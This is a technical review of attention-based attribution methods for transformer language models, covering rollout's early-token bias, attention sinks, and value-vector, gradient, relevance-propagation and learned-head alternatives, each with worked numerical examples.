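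In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) computed the mean, the maximum and rollout on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models to see whether different models attend to the same sentences of a prompt. The typical squared correlation between two models was 0.90 for the mean and 0.86 for both the maximum and rollout, so the scores appear stable across models. But two models can agree without either model's scores being faithful, and the scores barely predicted the effect of removing a sentence.

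People who use rollout on these models often change it. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (Han, Hyun and colleagues, 2025) applies it to models that answer questions about videos, to locate the object a question refers to. Standard rollout proved too noisy, with high scores in irrelevant parts of the picture. The paper's version gives more weight in the average to heads that attend strongly to some part of the video. It also computes a second map with a prompt about the background and subtracts it from the first.

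Attention flow seems to be used much less often. Metzger and colleagues extended it to GPT-2 in 2022, correcting for the different number of paths leading to each position, and still found that the first token received the most flow. The software that Azarkhalili and Libbrecht released in 2025 supports only models without a causal mask.

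## How a combined attention map misleads

The causal mask explains part of the first token's lead in GPT-2's attention flow, and the way trained models use the first token explains much of the rest. The meaning of the first word has little to do with it. An attention map can also give "cabinet" a high score when the information came from "keys", or when "cabinet" made "are" less likely.

### Early-token bias

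If a model attends equally to every token it can see, its attention map should be flat, but rollout gives much more weight to tokens near the start of the text.

This happens because the random walk behind the rollout scores can never move to a later token under a causal mask. The first token can attend only to itself, so a walk that reaches it cannot leave. The walk is a Markov chain (a process whose next step depends only on its current position), and the first token is an absorbing state.

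Softmax gives every visible token a weight above zero, so each layer offers another chance to reach the first token. If every position gives that token a weight of at least w in every layer, the half-and-half residual term makes the chance of moving there at least w/2 per layer. The chance that the walk is still somewhere else after L layers is then at most

(1 − w/2)ᴸ

and this shrinks towards zero as L grows. With three tokens and equal attention, the adjusted rows are (1, 0, 0), (0.25, 0.75, 0) and (0.17, 0.17, 0.67), and the rollout scores for the last position are:

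| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 32 | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |

This bias can make a map look right by accident. For "The keys to the cabinet probably" and 12 layers of equal attention, rollout gives 0.89 to "The", 0.075 to "keys" and 0.003 to "cabinet". The score for "keys" is 24 times the score for "cabinet", which agrees with the grammar even though the model in this calculation treats all words alike. Changing the order of the nouns, as in "By the cabinet the keys probably", can reveal the problem. If "cabinet" now gets the higher score while the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the position of the nouns probably explains both maps.

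*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token exponentially fast as layers are added, regardless of the text. Masking all but a few preceding tokens at each position slows this down but doesn't prevent it. The proof leaves out residual connections. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) includes them and finds that the outcome depends on how much weight each layer gives to attention relative to the residual connection. If attention's shares add up to an infinite sum as layers are added, as they do when every share is one half, the scores still converge on the first token. If the shares shrink fast enough for the sum to stay finite, later tokens keep part of the score.

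For equal attention in a long text, Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, derived the exact shape of the bias. Let x be a token's position as a fraction of the text's length. With H layers and no residual connections, the density of the score at x is

(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

With one layer, every position in the text gets the same score. Integrating the formula shows that the first tenth of the text receives 33% of the total score with two layers, 80% with four and 97% with six.

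Some of the preference for early tokens is real, however. Chowdhury used gradients to measure how strongly each of 2,048 input tokens affected the final state of a 24-layer Qwen2 model with random weights. Influence was high at the start of the text, low in the middle and very high at the last token. The trained version kept this general shape and added local peaks, some at boundaries between documents. Analysts should therefore expect early tokens to have some influence in any left-to-right model, but not the near-total dominance that rollout gives them in deep models.

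Abnar and Zuidema suggested normalising by the receptive field, meaning the set of positions that a token can attend to, but gave no formula. The obvious version multiplies each row by the number of tokens visible from that position. This can't change the ranking within a row, and rescaling the rows to sum to 1 cancels it. Dividing each rollout score by the score that equal attention would give the same position seems more useful. In the two-layer example of the previous section, only "cabinet" scores higher than it would under equal attention, with a ratio of 0.39/0.24 = 1.65, compared with 0.25/0.32 = 0.78 for "keys" and 0.36/0.44 = 0.81 for "probably".

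Dividing by the score a token would get under equal attention works poorly in deep models. With 32 layers, that score is about two millionths for the third token, so the division greatly magnifies small differences in attention. It also corrects only for the mask, so any preference for the first token that the model learned in training remains.

### Attention sinks

That learned preference can be very strong. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B went to the start marker. By the formula above, a weight of 0.8 on the start marker in every layer would leave less than 0.3% of the rollout score for all other tokens after 12 layers.

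A head's attention weights have to sum to 1, even when the text contains nothing relevant to that head. Every position can attend to the first token, and if that token's value vector is close to zero, a head that attends to it changes almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. In their example, the start marker had the smallest value vector and the apostrophe the largest.

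They argue that sinks are useful because sinks limit how much information mixes between positions. When they changed one word of a prompt to Gemma 7B, for instance "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the other positions if the start marker was missing. Their argument also implies that larger models should have stronger sinks. In Llama 3.1, 46% of heads in the 8B model gave the first token an average weight above 0.8, compared with 78% in the 405B model. Small models they trained on texts of only 128 tokens developed almost no sinks.

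The Gemma experiment is hard to interpret because removing the start marker can damage a model in other ways. One small model trained for the same study had always seen the marker in first place during training. Without it, the sink disappeared, but the model's prediction error (its loss) rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A cleaner map made by deleting the marker may therefore describe a model that no longer works properly.

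*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) examines how one model produces its sink. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of the paper's texts gave the first position an average weight of 0.563. Erasing the first token's word vector left this weight at 0.561, but replacing its position vector with that of the second position reduced it to 0.017. So in GPT-2, almost any word in the first position would become the sink. Other models lack some part of GPT-2's mechanism and still form sinks, so a correction that works for one model may fail for another.

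A sink appears in a map as one bright column that hardly changes from sentence to sentence. In *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) computed rollout maps of two texts for six models: BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. Nearly all the score fell on a few unimportant tokens, and the maps of the two texts were hard to tell apart. BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA have no causal mask, so the mask can't be the only cause of this concentration.

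Liang and colleagues also trained a network to work out a sentence's grammatical structure from its attention map alone. For the three left-to-right models, the network linked 44–54% of words to the correct governing word when given rollout maps, and 62–64% when given the plain mean over layers. The team had already removed the most extreme scores from both kinds of map, so deleting the bright column did not fully restore the information rollout had lost.

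Their rule for extreme scores sets any score more than three standard deviations above its row's mean to zero and rescales the rest. It can't remove anything from a row of ten or fewer tokens, because no score in so short a row can be that far above the mean. In a longer text, it could remove a word that matters. Identifying the attention sink by its position and small value vector is safer than identifying it by its score.

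An analyst who has found the sink can keep it in the map or remove it and rescale the other weights. Fu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, show what rescaling discards. If the sink's value vector is zero and its weight is s, then

head output = (1 − s) × weighted sum of the other value vectors, with weights rescaled to sum to 1

The factor 1 − s measures how active the head is, and rescaling each head separately removes it. Suppose two heads at "probably" have these invented weights:

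| Head | Start marker | keys | cabinet | keys, rescaled | cabinet, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the analyst rescales each head and then averages, "keys" and "cabinet" both get 0.50, because the nearly inactive head A counts as much as head B. Averaging first and rescaling afterwards gives 0.26 for "keys" and 0.74 for "cabinet", which reflects the activity of the two heads much better. An analyst who averages heads should therefore keep the sink in until the final rescaling.

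With rollout, correcting for the sink only at the end doesn't help much, because the sink absorbs more of the score at every layer. One option is to add the sink's weight to the position's weight on itself before multiplying the layers' attention matrices, since a head that adds almost nothing leaves the state nearly unchanged. This correction is rough and depends on the sink's value vector being small, which the analyst should check in each layer.

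Some recent models have no sink on the first token. GPT-OSS adds a learned term to the softmax denominator, which serves the same purpose as a sink but doesn't belong to any token. The weights on the actual tokens therefore sum to less than 1, which is not an error. Qwen3-Next multiplies each head's output by a gate, a separate factor that depends on the current state. Its attention weights sum to 1 but don't show how active the head is, so an average over heads should take the gate into account.

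### Attention to a position is not attention to a word

Even without an attention sink, each position in the upper layers mixes information from several words, so attention to "cabinet" may retrieve whether "keys" is singular or plural. A heat map hides this because it labels each column with the input word at that position.

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured this mixing in BERT by using gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the state at each position. A position's own token contributed a median of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own in 30% of cases.

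The original word can usually still be recovered from a state, however. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the states back to the input vectors, then looked for the closest token in the same text. This found the right token 93% of the time even in the last layer. Because a word can be recovered from a state that consists mostly of information from other words, "mixing" describes this better than "loss of identity".

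Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Explain't*, conclude more harshly that the relations people see in such maps are artefacts. They looked for relations such as that between "Labradoodle" and "dog" in attention patterns, but gave up because states in the middle layers no longer pointed in nearly the same direction as the original word vectors. Their inference from this seems too strong, because the result from BERT shows that a suitable transformation can still recover the word from a state that has moved far from its original vector. They also give no figures for this part of their work, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

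When they shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, the resulting maps still appeared linguistically structured. A map that seems to make grammatical sense is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that grammar.

To check for mixing in a particular sentence, an analyst can run the model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" and compare the states at "cabinet" layer by layer. Only the second word differs, so any difference at "cabinet" must come from that word. If the states differ clearly by layer 8, say, then attention to "cabinet" in layer 9 may well be retrieving whether the subject is singular or plural. Replacing "The" with "My" shows roughly how large a difference an unimportant change produces.

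Brunner and colleagues also proved that different attention weights can produce exactly the same output. Suppose the value vector of "to" lies halfway between those of "keys" and "cabinet". A head that puts all its weight on "to" then has the same output as one that splits its weight equally between the two nouns. Because the weights must sum to 1, other weights with the same output always exist once the number of tokens exceeds the number of entries in a value vector plus one. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so this applies to any text with more than 65 tokens.

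They therefore proposed "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the head's output. In BERT, it matched the ordinary weights less closely as texts grew longer, and the large peak on the separator token disappeared. The ordinary weights are still the ones the model computed, but in a long text, part of what a map displays may make no difference to anything that follows. A six-word sentence is too short for the theorem to apply.

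### What the weights leave out

Attention maps leave out the feed-forward networks, which can amplify or erase the information that attention heads bring in. A feed-forward network could turn a weak plural signal at "probably" into a strong push towards "are", or erase it, without changing the attention weights in that layer. The networks also affect attention in later layers. When Ran-Milo and colleagues skipped all of them in GPT-2, the average attention weight on the first position fell from 0.563 to 0.283. The map can't show these effects, so checking for them requires changing the input and measuring the prediction.

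Attention weights are also never negative, so a word that favours "are" and a word that favours "is" both get positive scores. Suppose a head at "probably" puts a weight of 0.3 on "keys" and 0.6 on "cabinet", and that a full unit of weight on "keys" would add 4 to the log-odds of "are" over "is", while a full unit on "cabinet" would subtract 0.5. The contributions are then +1.2 and −0.3. The map ranks "cabinet" first, although its effect was smaller and made the predicted verb less likely.

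In one of Abnar and Zuidema's examples, the model chose the wrong verb form after "here the NNS differ in that the female", where NNS stands for a plural noun. Rollout and flow gave that noun a high score, and Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this explains the mistake. But the distracting noun "systems" also scored high in their example with "article", where the model's answer was correct. A high score for a distracting noun therefore doesn't show whether it misled the model.

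"The keys to the cabinet probably" should be followed by a plural verb and "The key to the cabinet probably" by a singular one, but a head that finds the subject may attend to it equally in both. If the two maps are nearly identical but the predicted verb changes, the maps don't contain the reason for the change. Methods that combine the weights with value vectors or gradients can show whether a word makes a prediction more or less likely.

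The fixed residual share is the remaining omission, and it is the easiest to correct. Herasimchyk and colleagues estimate attention's share in each layer from the lengths of the vectors that the model adds together:

attention share = (length of new state + length of heads' output − length of old state) / (2 × length of new state)

For example, if the old state has length 10 and the heads add a vector of length 2 at a right angle to it, the new state has length 10.2 and attention's share is 0.11, not one half. If the share were 0.11 in all 32 layers, a typical rollout path would include three or four attention steps instead of 16, and much less of the score would reach the first token.

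Three versions of rollout were compared with gradient-based influence in 30 combinations of model and text collection. The error was the average distance, as a fraction of the text's length, that the rollout scores would have to move to match the gradient-based influence. It was 0.62 without residual connections, 0.60 with the standard half-and-half share and 0.09 with the estimated shares. In these models of 28 to 80 layers, the half-and-half share was therefore hardly better than leaving residual connections out.

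This is strong evidence against the fixed share in deep models, but it doesn't show that the improved rollout finds the right words. The comparison uses averages over many texts, which describe the influence of positions. For half of the models, the attention weights in all three versions contained no information about the words, and the estimated shares still gave a close match.

### Checks and baselines

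Position alone can produce a convincing map, so a score needs a baseline, which the analyst can get by scrambling the sentence. The analyst keeps any start marker and the predicting word "probably" in place and puts the five words between them in every possible order. Each word comes second in 24 of the 120 orders. If "keys" scores about as high in second place as the other words do, its position explains its score.

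Scrambled text is unlike anything the model normally processes, which may itself change the attention. Ordinary but unrelated sentences with the same number of tokens, such as "A letter from my sister finally", make a good second baseline. If their maps have the same shape as the original, the shape doesn't come from the words "keys" or "cabinet".

Before interpreting a combined map, an analyst can run the following checks:

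- Compute the map for equal attention with the same number of layers and tokens, and see how much of the real map it reproduces.
- Compare each word's score with its range over scrambled and unrelated texts, and with the map from a copy of the model with random weights.
- Move the important word to a later position and see whether its high score moves with it.
- Report the sink's share, and compare the ranking of the other words with the sink kept in and taken out.
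- Replace "keys" with "key", and compare both the maps and the states at "cabinet".
- Repeat rollout with residual shares estimated from the model instead of one half.

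## Adding value vectors, gradients or learned weights

An analyst can recover much of what an attention map leaves out by using other quantities from the same model, such as value vectors, residual connections and gradients. Several methods do this, and most need only a single run of the model.

A small invented example helps to compare them. Suppose a head in the last layer divides its attention at "probably" among three tokens, and vectors have only two entries:

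| Token | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.6 | (−0.05, 0) | (−0.03, 0) |
| keys | 0.1 | (2, 0) | (0.20, 0) |
| cabinet | 0.3 | (−0.2, 1) | (−0.06, 0.30) |

The head's output is the sum of the last column, (0.11, 0.30). Suppose the first entry pushes the model towards "are" and away from "is", and the second doesn't affect that choice.

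### The length of the value vector

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, score a token by the length of its weighted value vector:

score of token j at position i = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖, where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

Here αᵢⱼ is the attention weight and xⱼ is the state at position j. W_V and b_V turn that state into a value vector, and W_O is the head's part of the matrix that the layer applies after joining the heads. W_O belongs in the formula because it can change the vector's length before the vector reaches the residual connection.

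In the example, the start marker scores 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and "keys" scores 0.1 × 2 = 0.20, although the start marker has six times the attention weight. "Cabinet" scores 0.31. For a layer with several heads, the analyst should add up a token's weighted vectors before taking the length, because vectors from different heads can cancel out. The calculation needs one run of the model and some extra matrix multiplication.

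The main test used BERT and 992 passages from Wikipedia. Measured by vector length, the special tokens and punctuation that get much of BERT's attention contributed little. Heads that attended strongly to the separator token tended to give it short vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between weight and length. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Vector lengths typically varied by about 22% around a head's average, so correcting for length makes a fairly small difference for most words. The correction mainly removes tokens that get a lot of attention but contribute little, and it also lowers the scores of common words, which had shorter vectors than rare ones.

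Kobayashi and colleagues then used a German-to-English translation model to match each English word to a German word, and compared the results with a reference alignment. Choosing the German word with the largest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8% in the best layer. Choosing the longest weighted vector reduced it to 25.0%, below the 28.4% of fast_align, a standard alignment program. These figures are for the English word the model had just read. For the word it was about to produce, the error rates were 47.7% and 41.4%. An early layer's attention at "probably" may likewise reflect "probably" more than the coming verb, whichever score the analyst uses.

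A length is never negative, so this score still can't distinguish a word that supports the head's output from one that works against it.

### The direction of the value vector

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, add direction by measuring how far each weighted vector points the same way as the output:

cᵢⱼ = ⟨oᵢ, αᵢⱼvⱼ⟩ / ‖oᵢ‖² = αᵢⱼ × (‖vⱼ‖ / ‖oᵢ‖) × cos(oᵢ, vⱼ)

Here oᵢ is the output, vⱼ is the value vector after multiplication by W_O, and the angle brackets stand for a dot product. The scores sum to 1, like attention weights, but a token gets a negative score if the dot product of its vⱼ with the output is negative. In the example, "cabinet" gets 0.82, "keys" 0.22 and the start marker −0.03. For a layer with several heads, oᵢ is their combined output, so a head that contributes little to the layer also contributes little to the scores.

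Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested the scores on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. They removed tokens by setting the tokens' value vectors to zero in every layer, then measured the change in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. If a score is faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should raise perplexity a lot, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should raise it very little. On a set of mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention on both counts, for every model and at every removal rate. Scores based on length fell between the two, and adding direction improved the results more than adding length did.

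The main test never removes attention sinks. In a separate test that allowed their removal, removing the tokens with the highest attention weights made the models collapse immediately. Under the test's rule, a large rise in perplexity indicates that the removed tokens were important, so the collapse would count in favour of raw attention. Cunningham and Muça Cirone instead treat it as a sign that attention weights overstate the importance of tokens without meaning. That interpretation is reasonable for someone who wants to know which words matter, but the collapse also means that the models need the sinks.

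Gradually shrinking the sink's value vector to zero in most layers of Llama 3.1 8B steadily raised perplexity. The sink's vector tended to point away from those of the other tokens, with an average cosine of about −0.2, so it cancelled part of what they added. A score of 0.03 in one head may therefore understate the sink's effect across the whole model.

The test also averages each token's score over all later positions, so it provides little evidence about any single prediction. In the example, "Cabinet" has by far the largest contribution weight because most of the output points in its direction, but that direction is unrelated to the choice of verb.

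### Adding the residual connection and normalisation

Vector lengths and contribution weights describe one layer at a time, so tracing information back to the input words requires combining layers. Attention rollout does this poorly because it gives the residual connection a fixed half share in every layer. In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues therefore extended their analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation that follows it.

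The residual connection is easy to include: the old state at a position counts as part of that position's contribution to itself. Normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. If the analyst takes the standard deviation from the complete vector, the rest of the operation is linear and applies to each token's part separately:

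normalised part = (part − its mean) / (standard deviation of the complete vector) × learned factors

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) also includes the second normalisation in each BERT layer, which comes after the feed-forward network. It leaves out the feed-forward network's output because the network is nonlinear and its output doesn't split into one part per token. GlobEnc takes the length of each token's part and multiplies the resulting matrices across layers, as rollout does, but without adding a fixed residual term.

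They compared the scores with a gradient-based measure of each word's influence, in versions of BERT trained on several classification tasks. The rank correlations for two of the tasks, judging sentiment and judging whether one sentence follows from another, were:

| Scores multiplied through the layers | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Attention weights, fixed residual share | −0.24 | −0.05 |
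| Attention weights, estimated residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Value-vector lengths | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Lengths with the actual residual connection | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus the first normalisation only | −0.21 | −0.06 |
| GlobEnc (both normalisations) | 0.77 | 0.78 |

Most of the improvement comes from the value vectors and the actual residual connection. Adding only the first normalisation removes all of that improvement, and adding the second as well restores it. A partial correction can therefore be worse than a simpler score, so an analyst who adapts the method to another architecture should test each component.

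These calculations are fast. For 256 short texts, Modarressi and colleagues computed all the maps in their comparison in about 5 seconds, whereas a gradient-based map of every layer took about 2 hours.

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, replace length with closeness. Their method, ALTI, measures the distance between each token's part and the complete output of the attention block, adding up the absolute differences between their entries:

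dᵢⱼ = ‖yᵢ − Tᵢ(xⱼ)‖₁
cᵢⱼ = max(0, ‖yᵢ‖₁ − dᵢⱼ) / (the same quantity summed over all tokens)

Here yᵢ is the output after the residual connection and normalisation, and Tᵢ(xⱼ) is token j's part of it. ALTI uses absolute differences because a few entries in these vectors are extremely large and would dominate if squared. In the example, which has no residual connection or normalisation, the formula gives "cabinet" 0.92, "keys" 0.08 and the start marker 0. A token whose part is far enough from the output gets zero, so the scores don't show when a token opposes the output. ALTI also multiplies its matrices through the layers.

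The main test deleted the highest-scoring words, up to half of the text, and measured the average fall in the probability of the model's answer. When BERT had to decide whether a hidden verb in a Wikipedia sentence was singular or plural, the average fall was 0.11 for rollout, 0.25 for GlobEnc, 0.32 for the best gradient method and 0.37 for ALTI. ALTI also had the largest fall on three sets of reviews, and did best when the test kept only the highest-scoring words.

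GlobEnc's scores agree closely with gradients in the test in its own paper, but on the verb task it did worse than every gradient method that Ferrando and colleagues tried. This is a reason to treat agreement with another explanation method as weaker evidence than an effect on the model's output.

Both methods were developed for BERT-like models, and both still multiply the layers' matrices together. In a left-to-right model, that multiplication favours early tokens, though less so when each layer's scores reflect the actual residual connection. Neither method takes account of which word the model predicts, so the scores for "are" and "is" are the same.

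### Scores for a chosen word

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, connect ALTI to the output. A model computes a word's logit by taking the dot product of the final state at the predicting position with a vector for that word, here called U_w. The final state is a sum of everything that the layers have added, so the logit is a sum too:

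logit of w = Σ (feed-forward outputs · U_w) + Σ (parts from each position, in each layer · U_w) + (initial state · U_w)

Each term in the middle sum shows how much one position raised or lowered the logit in one layer. To explain a choice between two words, the analyst uses the difference between their vectors, U_are − U_is. In the example, suppose that each unit in the first entry raises the log-odds of "are" over "is" by 10. The four scores for the same head are then:

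| Token | Attention weight | Length | Contribution weight | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.60 | 0.03 | −0.03 | −0.3 |
| keys | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.22 | +2.0 |
| cabinet | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.82 | −0.6 |

Only the last column puts "keys" first, and it also shows "cabinet" working against "are". The changes add up to 1.1.

These scores are still for positions, and each position's state mixes several words. ALTI-Logit therefore divides each position's change to the log-odds among the input words, using ALTI's estimate of the mixture at that position. If the position of "cabinet" adds 1.0 to the log-odds and 60% of its state comes from "keys", then "keys" gets 0.6. A word's score is the sum of these amounts over all positions and layers. The simpler version, Logit, credits each position's whole change to the word at that position.

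Ferrando and colleagues tested both versions on sentence pairs like those of Yin and Neubig, where a grammatical rule identifies the deciding word. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the deciding word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Some of the results for GPT-2 XL were:

| Type of sentence | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Gradient norm | Deleting the word | Random |
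|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, distracting noun | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Verb agreement, Wikipedia, subject farthest away | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| "This" or "these" before an adjective and noun | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Verb that requires a living agent | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| "Even" with words like "ever" | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

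ALTI-Logit is clearly best on sentences like "The keys to the cabinet", and its lead over Logit is larger when the subject is far from the verb. This makes sense because information from a distant word has more chances to pass through other positions. When the deciding word is close by, tracing the mixture can lower the score. On "that unlucky" before "person" or "people", Logit scores 0.93 and ALTI-Logit scores 0.62. The gradient norm scores highest in the last two rows.

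Deleting a word shows how the model's output actually changes, but this method often ranks the deciding word low. The shortened sentence may be too odd for a fair comparison, or the model may rely partly on other words, which a test that compares the rankings with grammar can't detect.

ALTI-Logit also doesn't assign the feed-forward networks' direct contributions to context words. Ferrando and colleagues found single units in these networks that consistently favoured singular verbs after singular subjects. Such a unit's input may depend on "keys", but ALTI-Logit gives "keys" no credit for the unit's direct effect on the logits.

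### Gradient-weighted attention

Gradients can carry an effect back through the feed-forward networks. Chefer, Gur and Wolf proposed in 2021 to multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the output score with respect to that weight. The gradient estimates how much the score would rise if the weight grew slightly. For each layer, the method computes

G = average over heads of max(0, gradient × attention weight)

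It then works upwards from the first layer, starting with R = I and replacing R with R + GR at each layer. The row of R for the predicting position gives the scores of the context words.

For the head in the example, with the log-odds of "are" over "is" as the output score, the gradient for "keys" is 2 × 10 = 20. Multiplying this by the weight of 0.1 gives +2.0, which matches the change in log-odds in the table above because nothing comes between this head and the output. In earlier layers, the gradient also includes the effects of all later heads and feed-forward networks, which the direct calculation leaves out.

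Unlike rollout, the method can explain a specific contrast, and heads with no influence on the chosen score contribute nothing. But the maximum in the formula sets negative values to zero, so "cabinet" gets 0 in the example instead of −0.6. To see the opposing words, an analyst can reverse the contrast and explain "is" over "are".

The method needs one forward pass, one backward pass to compute the gradients, and the slower "eager" attention code. Chefer, Gur and Wolf tested it mainly on models that process images, alone or with text, and those results may not carry over to deep left-to-right language models. A gradient can also poorly predict the effect of removing a word if the model's response is strongly nonlinear.

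### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and passes it backwards through the network until it reaches the input words. In a linear layer, each unit's relevance goes to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Attention is harder because it multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. The AttnLRP version of the method gives half of the relevance to each, while the CP-LRP version treats the attention weights as constants and sends all of the relevance through the value vectors.

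You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, show with a simple product that equal splitting can give arbitrary results. Take f = x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, so that f = 24. A network that computes (x₁x₂)x₃ first gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which then splits its share into 6 and 6. A network that computes x₁(x₂x₃) gives 12 to x₁ instead:

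| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, grouped as (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance, grouped as x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 |

Both networks compute the same function, so a difference between the scores for x₁ and x₃ can't reflect what the output depends on. Leave-one-out sets one input to zero at a time, which lowers the output from 24 to 0 however the network groups the multiplication. The three leave-one-out effects add up to 72, three times the output. When inputs interact, a method that divides up a fixed total can't reproduce these effects exactly, although it may still rank the inputs correctly.

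To see whether this happens in trained networks, You and colleagues built two image classifiers that used attention without a softmax and differed only in the order of multiplication. The two classifiers' AttnLRP scores had a correlation of 0.79 with each other and close to zero with leave-one-out scores. The softmax in a standard transformer prevents this particular regrouping, so the experiment shows that the rule has a weakness but not how much that weakness affects explanations of a language model.

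For BERT, they compared several methods with leave-one-out directly. They masked one token at a time on two sentiment tasks, one with short sentences (SST) and one with longer film reviews (IMDB), and computed the correlation for each text:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

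Treating the attention weights as constants more than doubles the correlation on short sentences but makes almost no difference on the longer reviews. On SST, the improvement came mostly from the middle and later layers. You et al. argue that the softmax rule goes wrong where attention is nearly even because it relies on the effect of very small changes, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole token.

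Even the best figure leaves much of the leave-one-out effect unexplained. However, leave-one-out scores are an imperfect guide to the effect of removing several words together. In a test that removed words one after another, both relevance methods separated important from unimportant words better than leave-one-out scores did, slightly on SST and substantially on IMDB.

Relevance propagation can explain the prediction of a chosen word or the contrast between two words, and it takes about as much computation as gradients do. It needs special backward-pass rules for each type of layer, so the analyst needs software that supports the model.

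### Value Zeroing

The methods so far estimate a token's influence from a single run. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, change the computation inside a layer instead. Their method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero in all heads of a layer, recomputes the layer and measures how much the state at another position changes:

Cᵢⱼ = cosine distance between the state at i with and without the value vector of j

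The token keeps its query and key, so the attention weights in that layer stay the same and only the token's content disappears. Deleting the token would also make the model redistribute its attention, so the score would combine both effects. Because the comparison uses the layer's final output, the score includes the effects of the residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward network.

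The main test used grammatical agreement in BERT, such as the choice between "do" and "does" in "The pictures of Martha [...] not disgust Anne". A good method should give "pictures" a high score at the position of the hidden verb. In every layer, Value Zeroing gave more weight to the words that determine the verb's form than the other methods did. Raw attention did worse than random scores, and value-vector lengths did clearly better than raw attention. Adding the residual connection and the first normalisation gave worse results than the lengths alone, which is consistent with the drop Modarressi and colleagues found with the same combination.

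The scores don't show whether the change in the state favours "are" or "is". They describe one layer at a time, although Mohebbi and colleagues also combine them with rollout. Computing the complete matrices takes about as much work as running the model once for each token, so for a long text Value Zeroing loses its main advantage over changing the input directly. It is most useful for finding the layer in which one position takes information from another.

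### Learning which heads to trust

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, return to plain attention weights but stop treating all heads alike. Their method, AT2, gives every head in every layer its own coefficient:

score of source s = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ × attention of head h in layer l to s

A source may be a single token or a whole sentence. AT2 sums the attention to the source's tokens and averages that sum over the tokens the model generated. In an invented example, head A has a coefficient θ = 3 and puts weights of 0.40 on "keys" and 0.05 on "cabinet", while head B has θ = 0.1 and puts 0.10 on "keys" and 0.70 on "cabinet". AT2 then gives "keys" a score of 1.21 and "cabinet" 0.22, whereas simply averaging the two heads' weights would give 0.25 and 0.375.

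To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues masked a random subset of the sources in each training example, half of them on average, and recorded the probability of the original response. They repeated this 32 times for each of 2,000 examples. They then trained the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the unmasked sources and the log-odds of the response. This takes about 64,000 runs of the model, but only has to be done once, because the same coefficients work for new texts.

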